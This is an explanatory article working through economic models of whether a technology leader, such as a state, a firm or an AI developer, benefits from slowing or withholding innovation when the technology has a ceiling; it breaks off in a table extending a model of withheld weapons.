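# Does a technology leader gain from slowing innovation when technology has a ceiling?

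## What counts as a lead, a technological ceiling and a slowdown?

A technology leader is a state or firm whose technology is more advanced than that of its rivals. A technological ceiling is the highest level a technology can reach, whoever develops it. A leader close to the ceiling has little left to invent, while the follower, the state or firm behind it, can still advance, partly by copying. The lead disappears once both reach the ceiling. A ceiling therefore makes it less safe to assume, as people usually do, that a leader protects its position by advancing as fast as it can.

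A leader that cares about being ahead might therefore prefer to approach the ceiling slowly, keep some of its inventions out of use, or agree with its rivals on a slower pace. In *America Needs a New 'Dreadnought Strategy'*, Blanken (2017) argued that the US military could prevent the rise of dangerous rivals by deliberately slowing its research. Whether such a policy can work depends first on what "a lead" means.

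### Measuring a lead

A technology's level can be measured on a scale from 0 to 100, with the ceiling at 100. Suppose, for example, that the leader is at 80, the follower is at 60, and each advances five points a year. The gap is the difference between their levels at one moment, here 20 points. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now, here four years. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader if the leader stopped today. It would also be four years if the follower invented everything for itself.

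A follower progresses partly through own research, which it does without learning from the leader, and partly through diffusion, which is copying or learning from the leader. A home cook who works out a dish by trial and error is doing own research. If he instead imitates what he tastes at a better cook's table, he is relying on diffusion, and he learns less from each dinner as his own cooking improves.

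Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a paper on agreements to pause AI development, works out what this does to catch-up time. In the simple version, own research adds a fixed amount *a* each year and diffusion closes a fixed share *δ* of the gap *G*, so the follower moves at speed *a* + *δG*. Suppose that own research gives our follower one point a year and that diffusion closes a fifth of the gap. Diffusion then supplies four of its five points. If the leader stops, the gap shrinks quickly at first and then ever more slowly, because there is less and less to copy. After four years about six points still separate the two. The catch-up time is

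*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) = 5 × ln 5 ≈ 8 years,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The leader is four years ahead on the calendar and has eight years before anyone draws level.

In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped, and 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion. None of these numbers is a measurement. The first two come from a published scenario about AI, and the third comes from fitting the model to them. The share from diffusion is also sensitive to the inputs. In the constant-speed version, with the same 12-month catch-up time, it would be 94 percent if the lead were four months and 58 percent if the lead were eight months.

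Differences in level and differences in time can also be distinguished in real data. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), the curves of telephone lines relative to GDP have nearly the same shape across various countries, but are shifted vertically and horizontally. The horizontal shift reflects how late the technology arrived, and the vertical shift is the difference in level that remains after allowing for this delay.

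The rule that a larger gap means faster copying has limits. Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps proposed it for whole economies in 1966. In their equation, a lagging country's productivity grows through its own innovation plus a diffusion term, which rises with the country's distance from the leader. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, compared this with a logistic version, which multiplies the diffusion term by the ratio of the follower's productivity to the leader's. A country at a tenth of the leader's level then gets only a tenth of the boost it would get from the original equation, perhaps because very distant technology is hard to adopt. Data on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995 favoured the logistic version. Of 27 countries whose schooling in 1960 looked too low for them to keep up, 22 fell further behind the United States, which Benhabib and Spiegel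 call reassuring but not a formal test.

Piazza and Zheng (2019), in *Innovate to Lead or Innovate to Prevail*, make the related assumption that a following firm's cost of innovation rises with its distance from the leader. This gives the leader an extra reason to hurry, since each step ahead makes it harder for the follower to catch up. The simple rule suits a close rival with good engineers, the kind a leader usually worries about.

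### Ceilings, plateaus and caps on the gap

Physics sets some ceilings. For example, the maximum share of heat that an engine can turn into work depends only on the temperatures between which it runs. In the example above, a leader that keeps its pace reaches 100 in four years. The follower is then at 80 and needs eight more years to catch up, so the lead ends about twelve years from now, however much the leader spends on research after year four. If the leader slowed down, it would reach the ceiling later but have a smaller lead along the way, and its best pace depends on that trade-off.

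A plateau is a long period in which the frontier hardly moves, whether or not anyone has reached the ceiling. While it lasts, it can look like a ceiling. Zeira (2002), in *Innovations, Patent Races and Endogenous Growth*, points out that talking films came almost 30 years after silent ones, and attributes the delay to know-how and demand that had to develop first. Twenty years in, an observer could easily have concluded that film could only be silent. During a plateau the follower narrows the gap just as it would at a ceiling, but the leader may pull away again when the frontier moves. A leader that mistakes a plateau for a ceiling may cut its research just before research becomes valuable again.

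Zeira's own model limits the pace of progress but does not cap the level technology can eventually reach. He assumes that only so many innovations are possible in each period. For example, the inventors of the car could not have invented the air bag at the same time. Extra research teams therefore pursue the same innovations as existing teams without speeding up progress.

Economists' models of competing innovators often limit the gap between firms, and this limit is easy to mistake for a technological ceiling. Chen and Ming (2022), in *R&D Heterogeneity and Countercyclical Productivity Dispersion*, describe two firms on a technology ladder that has no top rung, but the firms can be at most a certain number of rungs apart. If the leader innovates when the gap is already at its maximum, the follower automatically moves up a rung too. Chen and Ming justify this by supposing that old patents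 expire, or that a slightly better entrant replaces a firm that has fallen hopelessly behind. They add that very distant firms stop being competitors at all, as makers of horse-drawn vehicles did once the car had taken over. Several earlier models also limit the gap, one of them to a single step.

A cap on the gap between two firms can make the leader stop innovating. In Chen and Ming's model, profit depends only on the gap, so a leader at the cap would pay for its next invention and gain nothing from it. A leader at a technological ceiling also stops, because it has nothing left to invent, but it is about to lose its lead altogether. The leader at the cap is as far ahead as it can ever be, and nothing in the model makes the two firms converge at the top. Evidence that leaders stop innovating in a capped model is therefore a poor guide to how they should behave near a ceiling.

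An end point in a model need not be a ceiling either. Gan's index of AI capability stops at 1, the level at which AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In his baseline, the first country to reach that level ends the dangerous period for both countries. This makes it close to a finish line, a technology level that settles the contest for good once someone reaches it. Technology can still rise past a finish line, and a finish line affects a leader in nearly the opposite way from a ceiling, because the prize for arriving first doesn't shrink when the follower arrives.

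### Ways of slowing down

The plainest slowdown is for the leader to invent less. If our leader drops from five points a year to three while the follower carries on as before, the gap shrinks from 20 points toward 10. It settles there because at 10 points the follower also moves at three points a year, one from own research and two from copying. Catch-up time falls from 8 years toward 5.5. The follower never draws level while the leader keeps moving, since, in Gan's model, a leader is safe from overtaking as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. Below one point a year our leader would eventually lose its place. (These figures hold only while the leader still has room to climb.)

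A leader that withholds technology keeps inventing but fields technology below its capacity. Capacity is the best technology it could put into use. Suppose the follower can copy only what it sees in service. Our leader, able to field 80, fields 70 and from then on keeps its fielded technology 10 points above the follower's. The follower now advances three points a year instead of five, and the leader's reserve, the gap between its capacity and what it fields, grows by two points a year until its capacity reaches the ceiling. Meanwhile, the leader goes without the use of its best technology. If plans leak from the laboratory, the follower copies the leader's capacity, and the leader gains nothing from withholding.

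Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms whose new capabilities stay hidden until they deploy them. They find that a longer delay before deployment makes shared restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a bigger lead before the other can respond.

In a mutual slowdown, both leader and follower go slower, by treaty, rule or shared restraint. This preserves the gap only if the limits cover copying as well as research. If both sides in the example halve their research, the leader makes 2.5 points a year and the follower's own research adds half a point, while copying continues as before. The gap then shrinks toward 10 points, but the calendar lag returns to four years because both sides now advance more slowly. A complete pause holds the gap at 20 points if it also bars the follower from adopting the leader's technology.

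A lead can become less secure during a pause even if the visible gap stays the same. In Gan's calibration, computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that secretly breaks the agreement has more of it to use the later it starts. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started at the outset, but only 5.7 months if it started after two years.

The leader may also try to slow only the rival, using export controls to hamper the follower's own research or secrecy to hamper diffusion. In the example, halving either the follower's own research or its rate of copying raises the catch-up time from 8 years to about 11. If the leader keeps making five points a year and the ceiling is far off, halving the follower's research eventually widens the gap from 20 to 22.5 points, while halving its rate of copying widens it to 40. Secrecy also delays the follower more in the cases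 Gan runs with his fuller model, where halving diffusion adds 2.9 months to a 12-month catch-up time and cutting the follower's own research speed by 25 percent adds 1.5. He leaves out what either policy would cost and whether a government could carry it out.

### What a lead is worth, and when

None of this matters to a leader with an absolute payoff, a benefit that depends only on its own level of technology. A positional payoff depends on being ahead of a rival. In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, Frank (2005) reports that most people would rather have a 3,000-square-foot house when their neighbours have 2,000 square feet than a 4,000-square-foot house when their neighbours have 6,000. Yet most would also choose four weeks of holiday when others get six over two weeks when others get one, so housing is the more positional of the two goods. Frank also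 treats armaments as positional, since a country with fewer arms than its rival may lose its independence.

Scholars use the term "positional good" in more than one sense. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2026) traces it to the economist Fred Hirsch, who used it for goods in fixed or nearly fixed supply. There is only one first place in a technology, so it fits Hirsch's sense as well as Frank's.

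Profit usually depends on both a firm's own capability and its lead over its rival, and the balance between the two determines how much a ceiling hurts the leader. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls, less strongly, with its rival's. Profit is proportional to exp(*αA* − *βB*), where *A* is the firm's own capability and *B* the rival's. If *α* is 0.05 and *β* is 0.03, a ten-point gain by both firms raises each one's profit by about 22 percent. In Chen and Ming's model, the same gain would raise neither firm's profit. When the follower reaches the ceiling, a leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model loses some profit but keeps the benefit of being at the ceiling itself, while a leader in Chen and Ming's model loses its whole advantage.

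A leader that slows innovation makes a sacrifice now, while its lead ends later, so the timing of payoffs matters. A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much next period's payoff counts today. Someone who is indifferent between 90 dollars now and 100 dollars in a year has a yearly discount factor of 0.9. A benefit of 100 that arrives in twelve years, when the lead in our example runs out, is worth about 28 today to that person and about 89 to a more patient actor with a factor of 0.99. An impatient leader therefore has little reason to give up anything this year for a longer lead.

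### Keeping a lead and avoiding danger

A leader may also slow down because it thinks the technology is dangerous. This is separate from slowing to protect its position, which needs a reason that would apply even if the technology were harmless. Fudenberg and Koh's firms face a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and the risk begins once the more advanced firm's capability passes a safety threshold that rises over time. When the risk is high enough, restraint is an equilibrium and unlimited racing is not, but when it is low, both firms race. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) similarly finds that the lower and upper bounds on the technology level at which rivals stop both fall as the technology becomes more dangerous. Without the danger, Fudenberg and Koh's firms would have no motive for restraint, because capability in their model has no ceiling and development costs nothing.

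The two motives can lead to opposite actions. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader advances a chosen distance past the safety threshold and then stops, while the follower keeps racing. The follower may catch up while the leader is still waiting, a loss the leader accepts in order to lower the risk.

From outside, though, the two kinds of slowdown can look much alike. When Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for a slower pace so that safety research could catch up, several rival executives agreed with him. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the leading firms.

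## How can a ceiling make a slower pace pay?

If a technology is harmless, a leader can gain from slowing down only through its position relative to the follower. A ceiling makes this possible because it limits how many inventions remain. Spreading them out gives the leader a smaller but longer lead than making them all at once, which leaves the follower a lot to copy. Which is better depends on how fast the follower advances by itself and on what the leader gets from being ahead.

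The small model below illustrates the choice. It is not a published result, and its round numbers are not estimates from data. The follower again moves at the speed *a* + *δG*, as in Gan's equation, where *a* comes from its own research and *δG* from copying. The model adds a ceiling *C* that neither side can pass. Research costs nothing, the leader can move as fast as it likes, and the follower keeps advancing until it reaches the ceiling.

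### A leader with no ceiling above it

Suppose first that the technology can improve forever and that the leader advances at a constant speed *s*. Each year the leader adds *s* points to the gap and the follower takes away *a* + *δG*. The gap stops changing when the two are equal, which happens at

*G* = (*s* − *a*)/*δ*.

If a follower gains two points a year from its own research and closes a tenth of the gap each year by copying, a leader that gains three points a year ends up 10 points ahead. A leader that gains five points a year ends up 30 points ahead, and one that gains ten ends up 80 ahead. Gan derives the same formula for the eventual gap and shows that the gap moves toward this level from any starting point. Slowing from ten points a year to five therefore shrinks the leader's eventual lead by 50 points. The leader gains nothing in return, because the larger lead would have lasted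 just as long.

A leader that stops innovating altogether does worse. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) simulates a market in which the leading AI firm stops all research while its competitors keep investing. The firm's capability falls rapidly relative to the advancing frontier, and the paper equates standing still with a rapid liquidation of assets. But this happens only because the competitors still have room to improve. Near a ceiling, they could catch up with the idle firm but not get far ahead of it.

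### Inventions as a stock that runs out

Now put the ceiling at 100 and the follower at 40. Suppose that the follower reaches the ceiling at date *T*, having started at *F*₀. It has then climbed *C* − *F*₀ points. Its own research supplied *aT* of them, and copying supplied the rest. Copying yields *δ* points a year for every point of gap, so the number of copied points is *δ* times the leader's lead added up over time. Rearranging gives

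total lead = (*C* − *F*₀ − *aT*)/*δ*.

The total is in point-years. A leader that is 20 points ahead for three years has had 60 of them.

If the follower does no research of its own and *δ* is 0.1, the total is 60/0.1 = 600 point-years. The leader's pace doesn't change this total, as long as the leader eventually reaches the ceiling. It can have a large lead that shrinks quickly or a small one that lasts for decades. Like the owner of an oil field, the leader can decide when to use the remaining inventions but can't increase their number.

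Through its own research, the follower climbs *a* points every year without copying, and those points add nothing to the leader's total lead summed over time. Suppose *a* is 2. If the leader jumps straight to the ceiling, the follower catches up after 13.9 years, and the leader's total is 323 point-years. If the leader stays just 10 points ahead for as long as it can, the follower takes 20.7 years to catch up, but the leader's total is only 186 point-years. So a leader that cares only about this total never gains by slowing down, even under a ceiling. Slowing down helps only if a moderate lead is worth nearly as much per year as a large one.

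### A lead that only has to be large enough

Sometimes a small lead is worth almost as much as a large one. For example, a shop that is slightly cheaper than the one next door may get most of the customers, and cutting its prices much further would bring in few more. Suppose the technology leader needs only a gap of *g* to be superior and gains nothing from a larger one.

The leader can be superior only while the follower is below *C* − *g*, because above that level there is no room for a gap of *g*. The follower therefore has *C* − *g* − *F*₀ points to climb before superiority becomes impossible. As long as the leader is superior, the follower climbs at least *a* + *δg* points a year. Superiority can thus last at most

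(*C* − *g* − *F*₀)/(*a* + *δg*) years,

and the leader gets all of these years by holding the gap at exactly *g*. If the leader jumps to the ceiling instead, the gap starts at *C* − *F*₀ and shrinks to *g* after

(1/*δ*) × ln[(*C* − *F*₀ + *a*/*δ*)/(*g* + *a*/*δ*)] years.

With a ceiling of 100, a follower at 40, a required gap of 10 and *δ* = 0.1, the two policies compare as follows.

| Follower's own research (points a year) | Years of superiority, gap held at 10 | Years of superiority, jump to the ceiling |
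|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 17.9 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 3.7 |

The steady pace does better in every row, but by much less when the follower does a lot of research itself, because the leader can influence only the copying. Jumping to the ceiling raises the follower's starting pace from three points a year to eight when *a* is 2, but from 11 to 16 when *a* is 10, a much smaller proportional increase. Without any copying, the follower takes equally long under either policy. For example, a follower that makes two points a year by itself takes 25 years to climb from 40 to 90.

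Innovating quickly shortens the leader's period of superiority, much as an overnight jump to the ceiling would, though no real leader could make that jump. Suppose that *a* is 2 and the leader starts at 50. At ten points a year, it reaches the ceiling in five years and is superior for a total of 11.5 years. At five points a year, it is superior for 13.5 years. At three points a year, the pace that holds the gap at 10, it is superior for the full 16.7 years.

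Impatience weakens the case for the steady pace here but doesn't reverse it, because both policies make the leader superior from the start and the steady pace keeps it superior for longer. If *a* is 2, the steady pace is worth 64 percent more than the jump with a yearly discount factor of 0.99, and 28 percent more with a factor of 0.9. Misjudging the ceiling also does little harm. If there turns out to be no ceiling, a leader that can keep making three points a year keeps its 10-point gap forever.

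A bigger weakness is that a gap of exactly 10 leaves no room for error. One unexpected success by the follower ends the leader's superiority until the leader responds. If the leader keeps a gap of 15 to be safe, its superiority lasts 14.4 years instead of 16.7. It could keep a smaller margin if it had finished inventions in reserve, which is one advantage of withholding technology over inventing less.

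The result also depends on the assumption that copying speeds up in proportion to the gap. In Benhabib and Spiegel's logistic version, a distant follower copies less well. Under the logistic rule with *a* at 2, the steady leader stays superior for 17.5 years and the jumping leader for 12.5. The steady leader's advantage falls from about seven years to five because a follower at 40 can't yet make much use of technology at 100.

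Economists have found similar behaviour in a game between two firms. *On the Reswitching and Convergence Properties of Research & Development Rivalry* analyses a model by the economist Lee under a different assumption about payoffs. A firm that has gained an edge over its rival stops doing research and starts again once the rival has narrowed the gap. When the two are far apart, only the firm that is behind does research. Both results hold under Lee's payoffs too. A leader that holds its gap at *g* behaves similarly, but it does research continuously instead of in bursts.

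### From a threshold to other payoffs

A threshold is an extreme case, but the same reasoning gives a rule for any payoff that depends on the gap. Each year uses up *a* + *δG* points of the follower's remaining climb. If a gap of *G* is worth *u*(*G*) a year, a perfectly patient leader should choose the gap that maximises

*u*(*G*)/(*a* + *δG*),

the payoff per point of follower progress. Where the ceiling leaves no room for that gap, the leader should go to the ceiling.

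With *a* = 2 again and a payoff proportional to the gap, a 10-point gap earns the leader 10 a year while the follower climbs three points, or 3.3 for each point climbed. A 60-point gap earns 60 a year while the follower climbs eight points, or 7.5 per point. The leader should therefore go as fast as it can. Every gap is equally good only when *a* is zero, and then the slightest impatience favours speed. In that case, with a discount factor of 0.95, the jump is worth 397 discounted point-years and the steady 10-point gap is worth 185.

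Next, suppose that the payoff grows with the square root of the gap, so that a gap four times as large doubles the payoff. The best gap is then *a*/*δ*, or 20 points. The leader holds this gap until the follower reaches 80, and then stays at the ceiling. This yields only about 4 percent more than jumping to the ceiling, and with a discount factor of 0.95, the jump yields about 6 percent more. Ordinary diminishing returns are therefore a weak reason to slow down. The reason is strong only when extra lead adds almost nothing to the payoff, as is the case above a threshold.

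Benefits that don't depend on the rival give a leader a strong reason to move fast. In Fudenberg and Koh's profit function, with the earlier weights of *α* = 0.05 on a firm's own capability and *β* = 0.03 on its rival's, a leader at 100 earns about 12 times as much as a leader at 50 when the follower is at 40. The jumping leader earns more for almost 13 years. The steady leader then earns more for a time, but never by much more than a third. A leader with such profits would have little reason to keep a steady 10-point gap.

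### Published models with a ceiling

Several economists have built a ceiling into their models, though usually not to ask whether a leader should slow down. Filatrella and De Liso (2019), in *Predicting one type of technological motion?*, study a firm with an old technology and a challenger with a new one. Physics sets a maximum performance for each technology, and the new technology's maximum is usually higher. A given amount of research money buys less improvement as performance nears the maximum. In their formula, the yield is proportional to exp[−*P*ᴹ/(*P*ᴹ − *P*)], where *P* is performance and *P*ᴹ its maximum. This factor is 0.37 at the start, about 0.14 halfway up and less than 0.0001 at 90 percent of the maximum. Both firms eventually stop spending, because further improvement costs more than it brings in.

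In this model, the old firm spends nothing on research while it is a monopolist, but starts improving its technology when the challenger appears, to keep its market share. Filatrella and De Liso call this the sailing-ship effect, after the faster improvement of sailing ships once steamships appeared in the 1820s. The old firm has no reason to hold back its inventions, because the challenger copies nothing from it. It also looks only one period ahead, so it wouldn't give up profit now for a longer lead. If the new technology has the higher maximum, slowing the old one can't stop the new one from eventually passing it.

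In the simulated version, a firm's market share is its own performance divided by the sum of both firms' performances. In the minimal model above, with *a* = 2, this payoff gives a patient leader only a slight reason for restraint. The leader does best by first going to 80 instead of 100, then reaching the ceiling by the time the follower is at about 54, which takes a little over two years. This is worth about half a percent more than jumping to 100 at once.

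*Technology Ladders and R&D in Dynamic Cournot Markets* (Ludkovski and Sircar, 2015) models firms that do research to lower their production costs. Costs can't fall below zero, so the technology has a ceiling. Unlike the firms in Filatrella and De Liso's model, these consider all their future profits. Yet market leaders tend to invest more than their rivals, because a cost reduction is worth more to a firm that sells more.

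A simple case with two firms shows why. Suppose the market price is 10 minus the total quantity sold, and making one unit costs the leader 2 and the follower 4. Each firm's profit is then [(10 − 2 × own cost + rival's cost)/3]², which gives the leader 11.1 and the follower 1.8. If the leader cuts its unit cost by 1, its profit rises by 4.9, whereas the follower would gain only 2.2 from the same cut to its own cost. The leader's profit grows faster than its lead, so by the rule above it should hurry. In the basic version of this model, firms also can't copy each other. A firm's chance of innovating depends only on its own effort, so the leader wouldn't slow its rival by slowing down.

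Firms can also improve simply by producing. *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing* (Cabral and Riordan, 1994) models firms whose costs fall with each sale until they reach the bottom of their learning curve, which takes two sales in the simplest case. If the firms are either impatient enough or patient enough, the leader is more likely to win the next sale, and its chance rises with the length of its lead. But even in the two-sale case, Cabral and Riordan construct examples where neither is true. A known end point therefore doesn't by itself determine whether a leader pulls away or falls back.

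Copying can also change how far a technology develops. Smrkolj and Wagener (2017) study firms that can start and stop both research and production, with knowledge spilling over between them. More spillover may reduce how far the firms develop the technology, and it can make it harder for the follower to catch up. In the minimal model, by contrast, more copying always helps the follower, and the leader can always go to the ceiling. If copying also discourages research, progress may stop well below the ceiling, and the leader may keep its advantage there.

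A limit that comes from danger affects a leader differently from a technological ceiling. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Each firm compares the percentage gain in profit from another small step with the added chance of disaster. If the step raises profit by 2 percent and adds a 3 percent risk, the firm prefers to stop, provided that its rival stops too. Once the technology is dangerous enough, each firm can count on this, because its rival will see it stop and then prefer to stop as well. A leader at a technological ceiling can't count on the follower to stop, because the follower still has reason to advance.

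In Fudenberg and Koh's later model, the limit is a safety threshold that rises at a fixed speed. When two equally advanced firms stand at the threshold, both do better by keeping pace with it than by racing if the risk from racing is at least (1 − *v*)(*α* − *β*), where *v* is the threshold's speed as a fraction of the firms' top speed. This expression is the profit growth that the firms give up by not racing. With the profit numbers above and a threshold that moves at half the top speed, it equals 0.01, or about a 1 percent risk of disaster per unit of time. A harmless technology never meets the condition for keeping pace. The follower in this model learns nothing from the leader.

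So the published models give little direct support for slowing down to keep a lead. The argument for doing so requires a ceiling, a follower that copies, a leader that looks well ahead, and a payoff that hardly grows once the lead is big enough. The firms in Filatrella and De Liso's model don't copy or look ahead, and those in the basic version of Ludkovski and Sircar's model look ahead but don't copy.

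### Slowing both sides at once

So far we have assumed that the follower keeps its own pace. If a mutual slowdown reduces research and copying by the same proportion, leader and follower pass through the same pairs of technology levels as before, but later, and each pair lasts longer. At half the pace, each lasts twice as long.

A mutual slowdown makes the early part of the path last longer, which gives it more weight for anyone who discounts the future. If the leader discounts at a yearly rate *r* and the slowdown cuts all speeds to a fraction *k* of their original values, the leader's average payoff is the same as if it followed the original path but discounted at *r*/*k*. At half speed, for example, the effective discount rate doubles. The leader therefore gains from a mutual slowdown if its advantage is due to shrink and loses if its advantage is due to grow.

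In the earlier example, the leader is at 80 and the follower at 60, each gains five points a year, and the ceiling is 100. The gap stays at 20 points for four years and then closes over the next eight. With a discount factor of 0.9, this future is worth as much to the leader as a constant lead of 10.2 points. If both sides move at half speed, the equivalent constant lead is 15 points, and if both stop permanently, it is 20. Without the ceiling, the gap would stay at 20 points at any speed, so the leader would gain nothing from slowing both sides. And if the gap were still growing toward its resting level, a slowdown would hurt the leader by delaying that growth.

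A leader that benefits from its own level of technology also loses from any slowdown, because both sides then reach higher levels later. This loss can outweigh the benefit of a longer lead.

Many leads widen before they close. If the leader starts at 50 and advances ten points a year, with the follower at 40 and *a* at 2, the gap grows from 10 points to 37.5 in five years, when the leader reaches the ceiling. It disappears about ten and a half years later. If the leader's payoff is proportional to the gap, whether it would accept a one-time offer of a permanent freeze depends on how patient it is and when the offer is made.

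| Yearly discount factor | Constant lead worth as much as carrying on, at the start | When the leader begins to prefer a freeze |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 points | At once |
| 0.9 | 17.2 points | After 1.2 years |
| 0.8 | 21.7 points | After 2.4 years |

The most patient leader accepts a freeze at 10 points immediately, because it gives great weight to the many years after its lead has gone. The less patient leaders want some of the coming growth first, but they too would accept a freeze well before the peak, because they foresee the decline.

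If the leader can choose when to freeze technology, it waits until its lead peaks in year five, however patient it is. While the gap is still growing, a short wait lets the leader freeze a larger lead, and it keeps its present lead in the meantime. A leader may therefore turn down a freeze for several years and then propose one, even though its preferences haven't changed. It may want a partial slowdown earlier. With a discount factor of 0.9, the leader in the table prefers half speed from the start, since this raises the value of its future from 17.2 points to 21.5. Its lead then takes ten years to peak, but stays near the peak for twice as long.

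The follower has to agree as well. If it loses exactly what the leader gains and both are equally patient, it will reject every slowdown the leader wants. Differences in patience can make a deal possible. Suppose the leader's discount factor is 0.99, the follower's is 0.8, and they consider a freeze at the start, when the gap is 10 points. The leader prefers the freeze because carrying on is worth only as much to it as a permanent lead of 2.7 points. The follower cares mostly about the next few years, when the gap would nearly quadruple without a freeze. For the follower, carrying on is as bad as being 21.7 points behind forever, so it prefers the freeze too.

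Both sides may also gain from slowing down regardless of who is ahead. In Gan's worked example of an agreement, each country gains 1.5 units from cooperating, before monitoring costs. Of this, 0.9 comes from a lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from saved development costs. None comes from a better position relative to the other country, because Gan assumes that the pause preserves each side's share of control. If the technology were harmless, only the saved development costs would remain.

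Competing firms can have another reason to slow down. Cabral and Riordan find that when a longer lead makes the leader more likely to win the next sale, learning leaves the firms worse off, although society as a whole benefits. Two such firms could both profit from agreeing to learn more slowly, at society's expense.

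## When should a state hold back weapons it could already build?

A state that puts its best weapons into service is stronger today, but it also shows its rivals what to copy. *Slowing Down to Keep the Lead in Military Technology* (Blanken and Lepore, 2011) models this trade-off and finds that a state with a large technological lead should sometimes keep new weapons out of service and release them only to outdo a rival's efforts. Blanken and Lepore developed the idea from the British admiral Jackie Fisher, who called it "plunging", and used it to reinterpret naval rivalries before the First World War.

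The "slowing down" in the title of Blanken and Lepore's paper refers only to putting weapons into service. The leader in their model keeps inventing at full speed but withholds some of its inventions. In 2017, Blanken and Lepore joined Stephen Rodriguez in calling for slower research. That goes further than the model supports, because a leader does not help its rivals by inventing something it keeps to itself.

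### The rules of the contest

In each period, a state either invents or copies. If it invents, it multiplies its capacity by a fixed factor *α* > 1. (This *α* is unrelated to the one in Fudenberg and Koh's profit function.) If it copies, its capacity becomes the level its rival fielded in the previous period. The state then chooses what level to field, up to its capacity. It can also withdraw from the contest.

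Suppose that *α* is 1.2 and the follower has a capacity of 100. The follower can reach 120 by inventing. If the leader fielded 200 in the previous period, the follower does better by copying, which takes it to 200. If the leader fielded only 115, the follower would rather invent.

War breaks out in each period with a fixed probability. Fielded weapons matter in both war and peace, but hidden capacity matters only in war, when a state can field what it has held back.

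Fielding more weapons strengthens the leader now (the direct gain), but it also gives the follower more to copy, which may raise the follower's capacity in the next period (the imitation effect). The leader's own future capacity is the same whatever it fields, so the only downside of fielding more is that the follower may become stronger.

Capacity has no ceiling in Blanken and Lepore's paper, where both states can keep multiplying it by *α* forever. Only the payoffs are bounded, so there is a limit to what even an enormous lead is worth. The paper's argument for withholding weapons therefore doesn't depend on inventions running out, unlike the argument in the previous section.

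### How much a leader should show

Theorem 1 in the paper covers a leader more than one innovation step ahead, which means its capacity is more than *α* times the follower's. If the leader is impatient, it fields its full capacity. If it is very patient, it fields only *α* times the follower's capacity. Otherwise it chooses a level between the two.

Even the most patient leader fields *α* times the follower's capacity, because the follower could reach that level on its own in the next period. If the follower is at 100 and *α* is 1.2, the leader can field up to 120 without helping the follower, but anything above that helps it. A leader less than one step ahead therefore has no reason to hold back.

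A numerical example shows how patient the leader has to be. The payoffs are illustrative and don't come from the paper. The leader starts with a capacity of 200 and the follower with 100. In peace, the leader's payoff is its share of all fielded weapons, so fielding 200 against 100 gives it two-thirds. In war, its payoff is the average of this share and its share of the two states' total capacity. The chance of war is 10 percent per period, and the contest continues after a war. The follower fields everything because it has nothing the leader wants to copy.

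If the leader fields all 200, its payoff is 0.667 in the opening period. The follower then copies the 200 while the leader reaches 240 by inventing. The leader stays one step ahead after that, at a ratio of 1.2, and its payoff is 0.545 in every later period. If the leader instead always fields 1.2 times the follower's capacity, the ratio of fielded weapons is 1.2 from the start, but the leader's capacity remains twice the follower's. Its payoff is then about 0.552 in every period.

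A leader that withholds weapons loses 0.115 at the start and gains only 0.006 per period afterwards, because hidden capacity is useful only in the occasional war. A perfectly patient leader needs 19 periods to recover the initial loss.

A leader that can release its reserve at any speed follows the pattern of Theorem 1. It fields all 200 if its discount factor per period is below about 0.85, and only the minimum of 120 if the factor is above about 0.955. At 0.9, it fields about 176 in the first period and all 200 from then on, although this is barely better than fielding all 200 at once.

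### Patience, innovation speed and the size of the lead

In Theorems 2 to 4, Blanken and Lepore examine three influences on how much a leader withholds: its patience, the speed of innovation, and how strongly its payoff in war depends on the rival's capacity. The example shows how each can change the amount withheld.

A more patient leader withholds more because fielding weapons brings a direct gain immediately, while the follower's imitation comes later. Faster innovation makes the leader field more. If *α* is 1.5 instead of 1.2, the follower can reach 150 without help, so even the most patient leader fields 150. With a discount factor of 0.9, the leader fields about 191 in the opening period, up from 176 when *α* is 1.2. If *α* were 2 or more, the follower could reach 200 by itself, so the leader would gain nothing by withholding weapons.

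The leader is more willing to hold back weapons when war depends more on capacity, because a stronger follower then does the leader more harm. If capacity determines three-quarters of the payoff in war instead of half, a discount factor of 0.93 is enough to make the leader field only the minimum.

A higher chance of war similarly strengthens the case for holding back. If the chance is 20 percent per period instead of 10, a discount factor of 0.91 is enough to justify holding back. Blanken later advises a state to push its technology forward when competition is intense and hold it back when it isn't. This advice fits the model if "intense" means that the follower is within one innovation step, but not if it means a steadily higher risk of war, which makes a hidden reserve more valuable. If war is about to start, however, the leader needs its best weapons in service and has less reason to worry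 about what the follower will copy later.

A larger lead could make the leader withhold more weapons or fewer. The leader has more to lose from imitation, but it also gains more by fielding its best weapons now.

Suppose the leader in the example starts at 400 instead of 200. With a discount factor of 0.7, a leader at 200 fields everything, while a leader at 400 fields only about 330 in the opening period. With a discount factor of 0.96, however, the leader at 200 fields only the minimum of 120, and the leader at 400 fields more. This happens because payoffs are bounded. A leader with four times the follower's capacity is already so strong in a war that it loses little by giving up part of its reserve. It is also so far ahead in peace that fielding the last part of its lead adds little.

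### Adding a ceiling

The following extension, which is not in Blanken and Lepore's paper, keeps the example's rules and starting values but adds a ceiling of 250 that neither side can pass. The table compares fielding everything with maximum withholding, in which the leader never fields more than 1.2 times the follower's capacity.

| Period | Leader's capacity | Follower's capacity if the leader fields everything | What the leader fields under maximum withholding | Follower's capacity under maximum withholding |
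|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 | 120 | 100 |
| 1 | 240 | 200 | 144 | 120 |
| 2 | 250 | 240 | 173 | 144 |
| 3 | 250 | 250 | 207 | 173 |
| 4 | 250 | 250 | 249 | 207 |
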